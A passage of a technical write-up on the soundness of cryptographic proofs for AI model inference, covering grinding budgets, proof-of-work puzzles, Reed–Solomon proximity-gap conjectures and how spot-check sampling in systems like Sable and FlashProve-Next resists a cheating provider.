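To get ε, Solberg labels a transcript as doomed if it contains a false claim about the committed data. The false claim can be a column's fingerprint, the current claim in a sumcheck or GKR round, a total from the lookup argument, or an opening. Suppose the provider falsifies one rounding step. The wrong value isn't in the table of permitted values, so the lookup test, evaluated at a random point, almost certainly produces a false total. GKR turns this into a false claim about the next layer of sums, and later rounds pass the error on until it reaches a committed column,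 where the final evaluation proof exposes it. At each of these steps, ε limits the chance that the error disappears.

More lookups don't multiply the soundness error. A proof for 16,384 tokens splits its 7.2 × 10¹¹ lookups into at least about 670 batches, and one random draw tests all of them. If several batches contain errors, the proof passes only if the draw misses the errors in all of them, which is at most as likely as missing those in any one of them. Solberg can therefore use the bound for a single batch.

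His published argument is a sketch, and its definition of "doomed" needs two small repairs. First, the definition should include transcripts with an error that no challenge has tested yet. Before the first challenge, the transcript contains committed values but no claims about them, so under a literal reading it wouldn't be doomed even if a value were wrong. Second, the definition should ignore claims that a later round has replaced. Otherwise, a transcript with one false claim would stay doomed even after a lucky challenge. The sketch handles both cases correctly in substance, and neither repair changes ε.

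The theorem applies to false claims, where "false" means that no weights committed by C produce the claimed output. Taken literally, this condition almost never holds, for the same reason that plain soundness is too weak for inference. "The weights committed by C" should therefore be read as the weights from which somebody actually computed C. For an open model, these are the published weights. To use different weights, a prover would first have to find a collision, which the second term covers.

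Solberg states the theorem for one fixed statement, but a cheating provider may be satisfied if any of many false outputs is accepted. The argument extends to this case with the same bound. The transcript begins with the statement, so each query belongs to only one statement unless there is a collision. If the provider spends Q₁ queries on one false output, Q₂ on another and so on, the bounds Q₁ε, Q₂ε, … add up to Qε. The argument requires the hash to cover the whole statement.

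### Extracting the weights

Clients also need knowledge soundness. The knowledge error κ(Q) is the largest probability that a prover making at most Q random-oracle queries convinces the verifier while the extractor fails to recover a witness. Unlike the knowledge error of an interactive proof, it depends on Q.

The bound has the same form for hash-based proofs. We can call a transcript doomed if the strings that the extractor reads from the prover's hash queries don't contain a valid witness. A prover who convinces the verifier without holding a witness must then have received a lucky challenge or benefited from a hash accident. Ben-Sasson and colleagues prove that their construction preserves knowledge soundness in this way, provided the extractor for the interactive protocol also works without rewinding the prover.

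Proofs based on Pedersen commitments are harder to analyse because the data never appears in a hash query. The extractor has to rewind the prover and collect several answers to the same message. In Schnorr's protocol, two answers are enough. In a protocol with μ rounds, it may need k₁ different challenges in the first round, k₂ in the second after each of those, and so on, which makes K = k₁ · k₂ · … · k_μ transcripts in total. Attema and colleagues prove that protocols of this type have a knowledge error of at most

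(Q + 1) · κ,

where κ is the knowledge error of the interactive protocol. The loss is linear in Q, however many rounds there are. These protocols resemble sumcheck in that κ is the probability of getting at least one lucky challenge, so a prover gains nothing by collecting luck round by round.

The difficult part is the extractor's running time. A prover could prepare Q first messages, hash all of them, and use the answers to choose which proof to complete. If the extractor changes one answer to get a second response, the prover will probably switch to a different message, making the response useless, so only about one rerun in Q helps. An extractor that repeated this procedure inside every round would need about Q^μ runs. Attema and colleagues avoid this by making one test run before each larger search to check whether the prover has stayed with the same message. Their extractor needs K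 + Q(K − 1) runs on average, or Q + 2 for a protocol like Schnorr's.

For inference, this weakens the guarantee. The extractor recovers either the weights or two different openings of the same commitment, and the second outcome is supposed to contradict the hardness of discrete logarithms. But if a forger makes 2⁶⁴ hash queries, the extractor has to run it about 2⁶⁴ times, which takes at least 2¹²⁸ steps in total. Computing a discrete logarithm directly in a 256-bit group takes about as long, so there is no contradiction, and the security argument doesn't rule out such a forger. No known attack exploits this gap. Hash-based proofs don't have it because their extractor runs the forger only once.

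### Attempts that nobody sees

The Qε bound covers every proof the provider attempts, including those it never sends. The third step of the argument limits the chance that a lucky challenge occurs in any of the Q queries. If none occurs, the provider has no false proof that would be accepted, however many failed attempts it discards.

So Q can't be the number of hashes needed for the proof a client receives. An honest Sable proof for 4,096 tokens needs about 2¹⁹ challenges. Setting Q to this number would give an error of about 2⁻⁸⁴, but that is the limit for a provider that stops after one attempt, and the proof file doesn't record how many attempts came before it.

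Dividing the work among many requests doesn't help a cheating provider. If it makes 2⁵⁰ queries on each of 1,024 requests, or 2⁶⁰ in total, the chance that even one false answer passes verification is at most about 2⁻⁴³. The same limit applies if it makes all 2⁶⁰ queries on a single request.

Song counts queries this way for FlashProve-Next. The security claim covers the whole lifetime of the service and includes every attempt in which the provider draws new salts, commits again, abandons a proof or retries it. This is the right count because the provider can do all of these things without telling anyone. Queries on true statements can't lead to an accepted false proof, so they could be left out, but nobody outside the provider can tell how many there are.

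With a non-interactive proof, the provider also needs only one false proof to pass to fool everyone who checks it, because every verifier computes the same challenges. In an interactive proof, a hundred clients would each draw their own challenges, so the provider would have to be lucky a hundred times to fool them all.

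## Setting a grinding budget

In the error bound Qε, ε is the largest chance that one hash query lets a false proof pass, and the protocol's designer fixes it. Q is an estimate of how many hash queries a cheating prover will make in total, and nothing in the protocol depends on it. A client who thinks the designer's Q is too small can recompute the bound with a larger one.

### What Q counts

In Sable's bound, Q counts every evaluation of the transcript hash. Song sets two budgets for FlashProve-Next: Q = 2⁶⁴ for new queries to the oracle that produces challenges, and 2⁸⁰ for all hashing, including the leaves of Merkle trees. An honest provider might hash 2⁶⁰ leaves over the life of the service. If these counted toward the first budget, they would use up a sixteenth of it. Leaf hashing affects only the probability of collisions and similar accidents, which stays below 2⁻⁸⁶ even after 2⁸⁰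 hashes.

These two totals can't both be limits on a determined attacker. A provider able to compute 2⁸⁰ hashes could use them all on challenges. The bound is proportional to Q, so Song's target error of 2⁻⁴⁰ would then become 2⁻²⁴.

A budget also needs a time span. Suppose a specification allows for 2⁵⁰ queries per proof and the provider answers a million requests a day. After three years it will have made about 2³⁰ proofs, so the budget for the whole service is 2⁸⁰ queries. The provider could use all of them on the one answer it most wants to fake, so budgeting per proof doesn't protect any particular client.

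The span should therefore cover the whole time that anybody accepts proofs in that format. This can be much longer than the life of the model, because a proof file carries no reliable date. If a court in 2036 accepts a proof of an answer given in 2026, a forger has had ten years to work on it and can use 2036 hardware. A client can prevent this by keeping evidence of when it received the proof. It can also demand the proof within an hour of sending a fresh nonce. If the transcript includes the nonce, the provider then has only an hour to hash for that answer, although its total hashing over all answers stays the same.

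Someone who sets a standard for a whole industry may want to know the chance that any provider ever forges a proof, which depends on the combined budget of all providers. A thousand providers with 2⁶⁴ queries each have about 2⁷⁴ in total, which reduces security by ten bits. A client who deals with one provider only needs to consider that provider's budget.

### Hashes in time and money

Solberg's benchmarks allow a rough estimate of how fast a graphics card can hash. His card performs 371 billion multiplications per second in the degree-4 extension field. Each consists of 16 products of 31-bit numbers, so the card computes about 5.9 trillion products per second. One BLAKE3 compression takes about 800 additions, exclusive-ors and rotations of 32-bit words. If the card performs these operations at least as fast as it computes the 31-bit products, it can compute at least 7.4 billion compressions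 per second.

The table below rounds this up to 10 billion, in the attacker's favour. The price is based on Solberg's figure of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token proof, which takes 92.5 seconds of computing and so comes to about $2.50 an hour. The last column uses Sable's error of 2⁻¹⁰³·⁴ per query.

| Hashes | One card | 100,000 cards | Cost | Bound on Sable's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁴⁰ | 110 seconds | 1 millisecond | 8 cents | 2⁻⁶³·⁴ |
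| 2⁶⁴ | 58 years | 5 hours | $1.3 million | 2⁻³⁹·⁴, or 1 in 730 billion |
| 2⁸⁰ | 3.8 million years | 38 years | $84 billion | 2⁻²³·⁴, or 1 in 11 million |

The hash rate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, or 3.3 bits. Specialized chips could make a bigger difference. Bitcoin miners use chips that compute one particular hash function thousands of times faster than a graphics card. 2⁸⁰ hashes would cost $84 million if somebody built such chips for BLAKE3 and the price per hash fell by a factor of 1,000.

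A medium-sized company could therefore afford a budget of 2⁶⁴, and a large provider could do the work overnight. The $1.3 million buys a chance of at most 1 in 730 billion, so this doesn't show that Sable is weak. But a client who wants a Q that no provider is likely to exceed should use 2⁸⁰ or more.

### Proof of work

A designer can make each attempt take more computation by putting a hash puzzle before a challenge. The prover has to find a number, called a nonce, that makes the hash of the transcript and nonce start with w zero bits. A random nonce works with probability 2⁻ʷ, so an honest prover, who solves the puzzle only once, needs about 2ʷ hashes. A cheating prover has to solve it again for each new challenge, because changing an earlier message invalidates the old nonce, and keeping the message means finding a second nonce that works.

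Sable has a 30-bit puzzle before the verifier's random Merkle openings and an 11-bit puzzle before the lookup challenges. At 10 billion hashes per second, the 30-bit puzzle takes a tenth of a second, which is hardly noticeable in a 92.5-second proof. A 40-bit puzzle would take 110 seconds and more than double the proving time, and a 50-bit puzzle would take 31 hours.

Grinding makes the proof smaller. In Sable, each random opening adds 0.48 bits of security, so without the 30-bit puzzle the proof would need 63 more openings. Those could add as much as 55 MiB to the 134.8 MiB proof.

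Proof of work only helps against attacks that rely on repeated guessing. If the transcript omits the output, a forger solves an equation and succeeds on the first attempt, so proof of work delays the forgery by a tenth of a second. It also doesn't help against weights that are out of range or a circuit that computes its own challenges.

A puzzle also protects only the challenge that follows it. In the five-round protocol where an attacker has a 2⁻²⁰ chance of succeeding at each round, a 30-bit puzzle before the last round would leave the first four as easy to attack as before. With a 30-bit puzzle before every round, the attacker would need about 5 · 2⁵⁰ hashes, which one card could compute in six and a half days for about $390. Against Grover's quantum search, a 30-bit puzzle provides only about 15 bits of protection.

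### Where Sable's 103.4 bits come from

Solberg lists the error of every kind of challenge in the proof. All figures are in bits, and the last column is the security per hash query.

| Challenge | Without puzzle | Puzzle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions of the 153 Merkle openings | 73.4 | 30 | 103.4 |
| Random point for the lookup tables | 92.9 | 11 | 103.9 |
| The same point, for attention's lookups of its own keys | 93.0 | 11 | 104.0 |
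| Starting point for checking a block of constraints | 118.3 | none | 118.3 |
| One sumcheck or GKR round | 119.7 | none | 119.7 |
| Coefficients that combine several claims | 123.0 | none | 123.0 |
| Coefficients that combine the lookup batches | 124.0 | none | 124.0 |
| Folding a bad string into a good one | 163.6 | none | 163.6 |
| Sumchecks in the field of 2²⁴⁸ elements | over 240 | none | over 240 |

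The smallest total determines the system's security, because a grinding prover attacks the weakest challenge. In Sable, the weakest challenge is the choice of positions to open.

The lookup row is nearly as weak because a batch can contain more than 2³⁰ distinct values, and the error grows with their number. Solberg gained 2.6 bits by drawing a separate random coefficient for each entry of a table row instead of using powers of a single coefficient. The 11-bit puzzle is the smallest that lifts the lookup row above 103.4, since 10 bits would bring its total to only 102.9.

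These totals already include the puzzles, so it's easy to count them twice. Suppose a provider can afford 2⁶⁴ hashes. There are two correct ways to bound its chance of getting lucky with the openings:

- Every hash has a chance of at most 2⁻¹⁰³·⁴ of both solving the puzzle and selecting favourable positions, so the bound is 2⁶⁴ · 2⁻¹⁰³·⁴ = 2⁻³⁹·⁴.
- Every attempt costs 2³⁰ hashes, so the provider can make 2³⁴ attempts. Each succeeds with probability at most 2⁻⁷³·⁴, which again gives 2⁻³⁹·⁴.

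For the lookups, the correct calculation is 2⁵³ attempts, each succeeding with probability 2⁻⁹²·⁹, for a total of 2⁻³⁹·⁹. Reducing Q to 2³⁴ because of the puzzle and then multiplying by 2⁻¹⁰³·⁴ gives 2⁻⁶⁹·⁴, which is too small by a factor of about a billion.

With the puzzles, even an honest Sable proof evaluates the transcript hash about 2³⁰ times, so a provider that never cheats would pass 2⁶⁴ evaluations after about 17 billion proofs.

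### How many openings a proof needs

The 73.4 bits in the first row depend on how far a bad string must be from every codeword. If the string differs from every codeword in at least a fraction δ of its positions, one random opening misses the errors with probability at most 1 − δ, and 153 openings all miss them with probability at most (1 − δ)¹⁵³. A designer would like a large δ, because the proof then needs fewer openings.

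Folding is the obstacle because the verifier tests random combinations f + z·g of two strings, and a bad pair may happen to combine into something close to a codeword. In the four-symbol example, the mixed string folded to a consistent result for one challenge out of seven. A proximity gap is a theorem that limits the number of these exceptional challenges. If there are at most a of them, the error from folding is at most a/|F|.

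How large δ can be depends on the code's rate ρ, the number of weights divided by the number of symbols, which is 1/2 in Sable. Three values matter:

| Distance δ | Status | Bits per opening | Openings for 73.4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, the limit of unique decoding | proven | 0.415 | 177 |
| 28.3%, just below the Johnson radius | proven | 0.480 | 153 |
| 50%, the capacity | formerly conjectured | 1 | 74 |

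The Johnson radius is 1 − √ρ, or 29.3%. Only a short list of codewords can lie within this distance of any string. Solberg stays one percentage point below the radius because the number of exceptional challenges grows quickly near it. No analysis can go beyond the capacity, 1 − ρ, because a cheating prover can always choose half the symbols freely and find a codeword that matches them.

The proven bound thus requires about twice as many openings as the conjectured one. A designer who trusted the conjecture could use 74 openings and a 30-bit puzzle and claim 104 bits. At the proven distance, the same proof has 74 · 0.48 + 30 = 65.5 bits. With Q = 2⁶⁴, the proven bound on its error would be about one in three.

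### The conjectures since 2025

Two papers refuted the conjectures in the same week of November 2025. *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) disproved three versions that reach up to capacity. Designers had used them to choose parameters for FRI and three related tests, DEEP-FRI, STIR and WHIR.

A counting argument rules out setting δ at capacity, which is 50% for rate 1/2. With 31-bit symbols at this rate, a typical string has an enormous number of codewords within distance δ once δ is within about 3.2 percentage points of capacity. Crites and Stewart propose new conjectures that cover δ only up to this limit. If those are true, each opening over such a field adds about 0.91 bits of security, so a design that counted 100 bits from 100 openings would have about 91.

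Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues (2025), in *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes*, found failures further from capacity. They showed that for any fixed power of the codeword length n, some Reed–Solomon codes have more exceptional challenges than that power, at a distance clearly below capacity. The usual hope was that one fixed power would be enough for all codes. For some codes of rate 1/16, the number of exceptional challenges jumps from about n to almost n² at the Johnson radius. Kambiré (2026), in *Proximity Gaps Conjecture Fails Near Capacity over Prime Fields*, completed a proof sketched by Krachun and Kazanin that proximity gaps also fail for a family of codes over prime fields, at distances within a constant times 1/log n of capacity.

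These results concern particular families of codes, and disproving a conjecture doesn't automatically yield an attack, but Ben-Sasson and colleagues do describe attacks on some proof systems with very simple constraints. For most deployed parameters, the real security lies somewhere between the proven and advertised figures, and nobody knows where. For systems that prove Ethereum transactions, Kadianakis (2025) writes in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* that a figure advertised as 100 bits "might actually be 80".

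Sable doesn't depend on these conjectures, but its analysis has a gap. Solberg combines columns of different lengths, folds twice between commitments and works near the Johnson radius, and he knows of no published theorem that covers all three together. He points out that the folding row has about 60 bits to spare, so small losses there don't matter. That margin wouldn't help if the argument failed completely near the Johnson radius. If only the unique-decoding analysis held, the 153 openings would give 63.5 bits and the total would fall to 93.5.

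Recent results have improved the bounds on exceptional challenges below the Johnson radius. For Sable's codewords of 2²⁴ symbols, the theorem that Solberg uses allows about 2⁸⁴ exceptional challenges, which is harmless in a field of 2²⁴⁸ elements but would leave less than 40 bits of security in the smaller field of 2¹²⁴. Ben-Sasson and colleagues reduced the dependence on the codeword length n from n² to n, which would save about 24 bits here if the constants are similar. *Affine Combiners for Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps* (2026) removes the remaining factor of n by combining strings in a different way. Neither result changes Sable's total, which depends on the openings, but both help designers who want to fold in smaller fields.

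Some codes have stronger proven proximity gaps than plain Reed–Solomon codes. *Optimal Proximity Gap for Folded Reed–Solomon Codes via Subspace Designs* (2026) proves proximity gaps up to capacity for folded Reed–Solomon codes, which group several symbols into one. *Locality of Curve-Decoding and Improved Proximity Gaps* (2026) reports similar results for Reed–Solomon codes with randomly chosen evaluation points. Sable can't use these results directly because its evaluation points form a subgroup.

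For plain codes, progress beyond the Johnson radius will probably be slow. Both November papers show that a sufficiently strong proximity gap would also settle old questions about how many codewords can lie near a string. The Ethereum Foundation has offered a million dollars in prizes for proving or disproving the remaining conjectures, which *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) surveys. In August 2026 the Foundation opened a public contest in which people use AI agents to raise a machine-checked security bound for one set of parameters towards 128 bits (Ethereum Foundation, *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration*, 2026).

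### 100 or 128 bits

With 100 bits per query, a budget of 2⁶⁴ queries leaves an error of 2⁻³⁶, and a budget of 2⁸⁰ leaves 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. With 128 bits, the errors fall to 2⁻⁶⁴ and 2⁻⁴⁸.

Kadianakis argues that systems that prove Ethereum blocks should have 128 proven bits, because a single forged proof would let an attacker create or steal money on a network that holds hundreds of billions of dollars. He proposes 100 proven bits by the end of May 2026 as an intermediate step. *zkEVM Security Sprint* (Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis, 2026) gives early December 2026 as the current deadline for 128 bits.

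Sable meets the first target but can't reach the second just by adding openings. The number of openings would have to rise from 153 to 205, but a challenge drawn from a field of 2¹²⁴ elements gives at most 124 bits. Solberg would also have to use a larger field for the sumchecks, which are most of the computation, or put small puzzles before most of the half a million challenges.

Song's default, an error of 2⁻⁴⁰ for Q = 2⁶⁴, corresponds to 104 bits per query. Sable falls 0.6 bits short. Two more openings and a 12-bit puzzle before the lookups would make up the difference.

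For inference, about 100 bits seem sufficient if they are proven and apply to each hash query. A false answer rarely gives its author immediate control of billions of dollars, and 2⁸⁰ hashes are already beyond most budgets. But a client can't tell from "100 bits" alone whether the bits are proven and apply to each query. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Attestable, a company that offers inference proofs, claims 100 bits without publishing the field, the number of openings, the proof-of-work settings or a soundness analysis, so the number could refer to a proven bound or to one of the refuted conjectures.

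### What nesting costs

Kadianakis also asks for proofs of at most 300 KiB, about 460 times smaller than a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens. Reductions of that size usually require recursion.

An attacker can forge either the inner or the outer proof, so the combined proof is only as secure as the weaker one. A 128-bit inner proof inside an 80-bit outer proof gives 80 bits of security. If d layers are equally strong, their errors add up to at most d times the error of one, which lowers security by at most log₂ d bits, or two bits for four layers. Splitting a computation into many proofs side by side does not lower security as long as Q covers the hashing for all of them.

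Extraction can lose more security. To show that the provider holds the weights, the extractor has to recover the inner proof from the outer prover, then the proof inside that one, and so on. If each step needs c runs of the prover, d layers need cᵈ runs. With c = 2¹⁰, four layers need 2⁴⁰ runs, and the innermost proof would have to be secure against an attacker with 2⁴⁰ times the original computing power. Extractors that read hash queries avoid the repeated runs, but for the inner proof a designer can only assume that such an extractor exists, and that assumption doesn't quantify the security loss.

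The connections between proofs can fail too, even if every proof is sound. Khovratovich and colleagues note that assumptions about how the parts fit together often go unstated. For example, if an outer proof doesn't fix the inner proof's weight commitment, a provider could use a valid proof about a different model. The Ethereum Foundation therefore asks each team to describe its whole architecture and sketch a proof that the complete system is sound.

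### Whether motives justify a smaller Q

A provider that wants to save money has little reason to grind. Solberg's figures put the cost of computing 4,096 tokens at about 0.15 cents, since the proof costs 6.4 cents and takes 41 to 50 times as long as the inference. Finding a lucky challenge takes about 1/ε hashes, so one can compare the price of a forgery with its value:

| Security per query | Expected cost of one forgery |
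|---|---|
| 40 bits | 8 cents |
| 60 bits | $80,000 |
| 80 bits | $84 billion |
| 103.4 bits | about $10¹⁸ |

Even 40 bits would make it unprofitable to forge a proof just to avoid one inference. On this argument, a designer could assume a grinding budget of 2⁴⁰ or less and use fewer openings.

But some false answers are worth far more than the computing they save. $80,000 is not much to a provider that wants to convince a regulator that its model gave a harmless answer, or to win a lawsuit over a medical recommendation. The forger may also be someone other than the provider, such as an intruder who uses stolen computing time and pays nothing per hash.

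Penalties don't change this, because they deter only a cheat who might be caught, and nobody sees a grinding provider's failed attempts.

Song's FlashProve-Next instead treats the provider as fully malicious when it sets Q, and uses motives to decide how much wrong computation to tolerate, based on which forms of cheating save money. This division seems better because a client can estimate what a provider saves by using a smaller model, but can't know everything the provider might gain from one particular lie.

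Planning for a large Q also adds little overhead to a full proof. Fourteen more bits would require 30 more openings in Sable and a 25-bit puzzle before the lookups, and the proof would grow by at most 20%. A designer has more reason to limit the number of extra bits in a spot-check proof, where each one requires the prover to prove more of the computation.

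## Grinding against spot checks and sampling seeds

A spot-check proof costs less than a full proof because it covers only a random sample of the computation. The provider commits to all the intermediate values of an inference, and a challenge selects some blocks of the computation, such as single matrix products or whole layers. The provider then proves only those blocks. Suppose a fraction s of the blocks is wrong and the challenge draws k blocks independently. The sample contains no wrong block with probability

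(1 − s)ᵏ.

For s = 0.5 and k = 20, a cheating provider's chance of passing is about one in a million. If the client draws the sample, the provider gets one attempt and almost certainly fails. If a hash of the commitment determines the sample, the provider can draw again after every failure and needs about a million attempts. At one hash per attempt, a graphics card that computes 10 billion hashes per second finishes in about a tenth of a millisecond.

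### Samples for a given budget

A provider with Q attempts succeeds with probability at most Q times the chance of a single attempt. To keep this below a target error e, the designer needs

Q · (1 − s)ᵏ ≤ e.

Taking logarithms gives

k ≥ (log₂ Q + log₂(1/e)) / log₂(1/(1 − s)).

The numerator is the security required per query, in bits, and the denominator is the number of bits each sample adds. For Q = 2⁶⁴ and e = 2⁻⁴⁰, the required security is 104 bits. A sample adds one bit if half the work is wrong but only 0.15 bits if a tenth is wrong, because most blocks are then correct.

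FlashProve-Next, which Song describes in an unreviewed preprint, applies this formula separately to three pools: the computation on the input, the computation for the generated tokens, and the choice of those tokens. If all the computation were in one pool, a provider given a 10,000-token prompt could generate an entire 500-token reply with a less compute-intensive model and still have about 95% of the work correct, because the reply accounts for only about 5% of the compute. Within each computation pool, the challenge samples blocks in proportion to the compute they require. The model commitment fixes these amounts, so the provider can't dilute its errors with many correct blocks that require little compute.

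| Wrong share s | Bits per sample | Samples per pool from the formula | Samples per pool in FlashProve-Next | Total for three pools | Proving cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 104 | 105 | 315 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.515 | 203 | 205 | 615 | 1.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.322 | 324 | 327 | 981 | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.152 | 685 | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6 |

Song's numbers are slightly higher because only half of the target error is allotted to unlucky samples, with a quarter for accidents with the hash function and a quarter for the proof's other challenges. Halving the error takes one more bit, so the numerator becomes 105.

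Song bounds the error across the three pools by the largest of their error probabilities instead of the sum. With 105 samples, a half-wrong pool survives 2⁶⁴ attempts with probability at most 2⁻⁴¹. A union bound over three pools would raise this to 3 · 2⁻⁴¹, or about 2⁻³⁹·⁴, which misses the target even before counting the other errors. The union bound is unnecessarily pessimistic because the provider has to fix its trace before it can query the hash, and a false response exceeds the threshold in at least one pool of that trace. To pass, the sample from that pool must miss every error, which happens with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵ whatever the other pools contain. If a second pool is also bad, the sample drawn from it using the same hash must miss every error too.

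Proof of work would save more in a spot check than in a full proof. A 30-bit puzzle before the sampling challenge would reduce the samples needed from each pool by 30 at s = 0.5 and by almost 200 at s = 0.1.

### Errors below the threshold

The security theorem promises nothing if the wrong share stays below s. Song describes a provider with just under half of its work wrong as certain to pass, but the checks are stricter than this suggests. The verifier rejects if even one sampled block is wrong, so the protection weakens gradually as the wrong share falls. With 105 samples from one pool, the chances are:

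| Wrong share | Chance of passing per attempt | Expected attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 2⁻¹⁰² | 2¹⁰² |
| 30% | 2⁻⁵⁴ | 2⁵⁴ |
| 10% | 1 in 64,000 | 64,000 |
| 4% | 1 in 73 | 73 |
| 1% | 35% | 3 |

A grinding provider can therefore hide errors in a tenth of the work with almost no extra computation, although a live verifier would nearly always catch the errors.

These figures depend on what counts as wrong. Each check compares a block's output with the block's own inputs, so a provider can skip a layer, report zeros as that layer's inputs, and pass because any matrix times zero is zero. Song skipped every second layer of Qwen3-0.6B this way, which saved 38% of the computation but made only 0.011% of the computation count as wrong. FlashProve-Next therefore also counts a piece of work as wrong if work it depends on, up to three steps back, fails a check. Under this rule, the wrong share is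 at least the 38% saved. Substituting another model or rounding the weights to 4 bits makes all of the computation wrong, so 105 samples are more than enough to detect either.

At least one attack still gets around the rule. In an 80-layer model, a provider could set the prompt's internal values to zero above the sixth layer. Song estimates that this would avoid about 70% of the work of processing the prompt but leave only about 4% of the computation marked as wrong. If the estimate is right, a grinding provider would need about 73 attempts to pass the spot checks. FlashProve-Next excludes this attack from its guarantee as too exotic, and nobody has measured how much it would damage the answers.

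Changing the meaning of a reply takes even less. If a provider replaces one token in a 500-token reply, 105 random checks of the token choices all miss it with probability 81%, so the provider will usually escape detection on the first attempt, whatever the source of the sample. Song excludes small changes of this kind too. A spot-check proof is good evidence that the provider did most of the advertised work, but a client who depends on a single word needs a full proof.

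### How a provider redraws the sample

A provider can get a new sample without changing its computation. The commitment contains salts to keep the committed values secret, and any new salt changes the hash. In FlashProve-Next, the root of the trace tree has its own 256-bit salt. The provider can replace this salt, compute the new root, and hash the transcript again without recomputing the rest of the tree. It can usually reject an unfavorable sample after checking the first few sampled blocks.

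Removing the salts wouldn't stop grinding, because a provider could still vary one of its wrong values. A proof of training has the same weakness if it derives its random choices, such as the order of the training examples, from a salted commitment to the data.

The better remedy is to choose the sample using a random number that the provider doesn't control, generated after the commitment is recorded. The number can come from a live verifier or from a public beacon, a service that publishes fresh random numbers at fixed times.

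| Source of the sample | Attempts per response | Checking by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Live verifier | one | outsiders must trust the verifier's record |
| Public beacon | one, if a register accepts only one commitment per request | outsiders must trust the register |
| Hash of the commitment | as many as the provider can afford | anyone can check the proof alone |

A beacon alone doesn't prevent grinding. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, point out that a provider could register many commitments before the beacon's next number, then use the one that gets the most favourable sample. It could also search old beacon values for a favourable one. They therefore require that an authenticated service record exactly one commitment for each request and that the parties agree on the beacon round in advance. Retries must not produce a new sample for the same request.

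The provider can still refuse to answer after it sees an unfavourable sample. The client then has no proof and can't tell whether the provider cheated or crashed. Somebody has to set deadlines and penalties for missing them, or the provider can refuse and try again without consequence.

### FlashProve-Next with an external seed

FlashProve-Next has a mode that takes its sampling seed from outside. When a reply ends, the server sends a 256-bit digest. The client or an auditor stores the digest and only then releases an unpredictable seed. The verifier later checks that the proof contains both the stored digest and the seed. The digest must fix the whole trace commitment, including its salts, or the provider could redraw after seeing the seed.

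This mode uses Q = 2³⁰ and e = 2⁻²⁰ for sampling. Halving the error adds one bit, so each pool needs 30 + 20 + 1 = 51 samples, for a total of 153 instead of 315. If each stored digest gets exactly one seed, a budget of 2³⁰ covers about a billion responses.

Outside randomness accounts for only part of this saving. With Q = 2³⁰ and the original target of 2⁻⁴⁰, each pool would need 71 samples, or 213 in total. The smaller budget therefore saves 102 samples, and accepting an error about a million times larger saves the other 60.

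The seed also protects only the choice of samples. The provider can still grind the challenges that test the algebra, because they come from a hash, so these challenges need the same security as before. Song's first runs in this mode opened 100 positions in the polynomial commitment, which gives only about 83 bits of security under the most conservative analysis. A later run opened 128 positions and reached 106 bits, with almost no change in proving time.

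Even with 153 samples, proving every response would be too slow. A complete run for Qwen3-0.6B took 570 seconds, about 103 times as long as the inference. Song suggests proving only about 1% of the responses, chosen after the provider has committed to them. This choice also has to come from outside, since a provider that picks the responses would leave out the bad ones. With a fair draw, a single bad response has a 99% chance of not being selected, however many blocks the proof checks. If a provider cheats on 300 responses, the draw has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

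### Sampling whole chunks of a model

Lim and Yong measured how easily a provider can grind a simpler design. Their system divides each transformer layer into two chunks and commits to the values at every boundary between chunks. It always proves the chunks next to the prompt and the answer, plus others drawn at random. The implementation isn't zero-knowledge.

The system draws chunks without replacement, so the formula changes. If b of the M available chunks are wrong and the system draws k, the sample misses all the wrong ones with probability

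C(M − b, k) / C(M, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For a single wrong chunk, this is 1 − k/M. In a test with Llama-2-70B, the system drew 3 of 161 chunks, so it would detect one wrong chunk with probability 1.9%. Drawing 20 would raise this to 12.4%. Even drawing 160 would leave a chance of 1 in 161, which a grinding provider could overcome in seconds if it could recommit quickly.

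A false answer may need only one or two wrong chunks. If the provider invents the values at one boundary and leaves the rest of the trace unchanged, the chunks on both sides are wrong. If it also recomputes everything after that boundary, only the chunk before it is wrong. Lim and Yong don't claim that a provider can produce every false answer this way. A provider that wants to save computing time has to falsify many more chunks, so it is easier to catch.

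The grinding experiment used a GPT-2 trace with one invented boundary, which made 2 of the 25 available chunks wrong. The boundary was then recommitted until the sample missed both chunks. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop and didn't require running the model again. For comparison, the experiment also kept one commitment fixed and drew samples with 2,000 different outside challenges.

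| Chunks drawn | Detection expected | Detection measured with outside challenges | Mean attempts when grinding | Worst of 200 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% | 8.8% | 1.11 | 3 |
| 3 | 23.0% | 24.5% | 1.35 | 5 |
| 5 | 36.7% | 38.3% | 1.64 | 6 |
| 10 | 65.0% | 66.1% | 3.00 | 16 |

The measurements fit the formula well. A check that would catch a cheating provider two times out of three delays a provider that grinds by less than 40 milliseconds on average. The external challenges were numbered strings, so the experiment tests the sampling but not the security of a real beacon. The software accepts an external challenge, but an operator would have to build the service that records commitments.

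Sampling saves a lot of time. For TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, proving 7 of 47 chunks took 22% of the time needed to prove all 47. The Llama-2-70B proof took 1,259 seconds, which is nearly practical for occasional audits, but generating the integer trace took another 13.5 hours.

When challenges come from outside, repeated audits can make up for weak individual checks. If the same single chunk is wrong every time, the chance of detecting it with the Llama-2-70B settings is 50% after 37 audits and 95% after 160. Requests that share a proof also share a sample. Lim and Yong proved twelve requests together in about a sixth of the time separate proofs would take, but the twelve count as only one audit.

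They also calculate the penalty needed to deter a provider that cares only about its expected profit. At a detection rate of 1.9%, the penalty has to exceed 53.7 times the gain from cheating, or 537 times if only a tenth of requests are audited. Neither figure holds if the provider can grind, because it will hardly ever be caught.

### Random paths through a network

Anchuri and colleagues check only the neurons on random paths through the network, and they rely on a live client. The provider commits to every activation before the client sends the challenge that selects a path. The client then recomputes each activation on the path from the committed weights and the previous layer's values. Checking isolated neurons worked less well in their experiments, because two similar models often differ noticeably only in the later layers.

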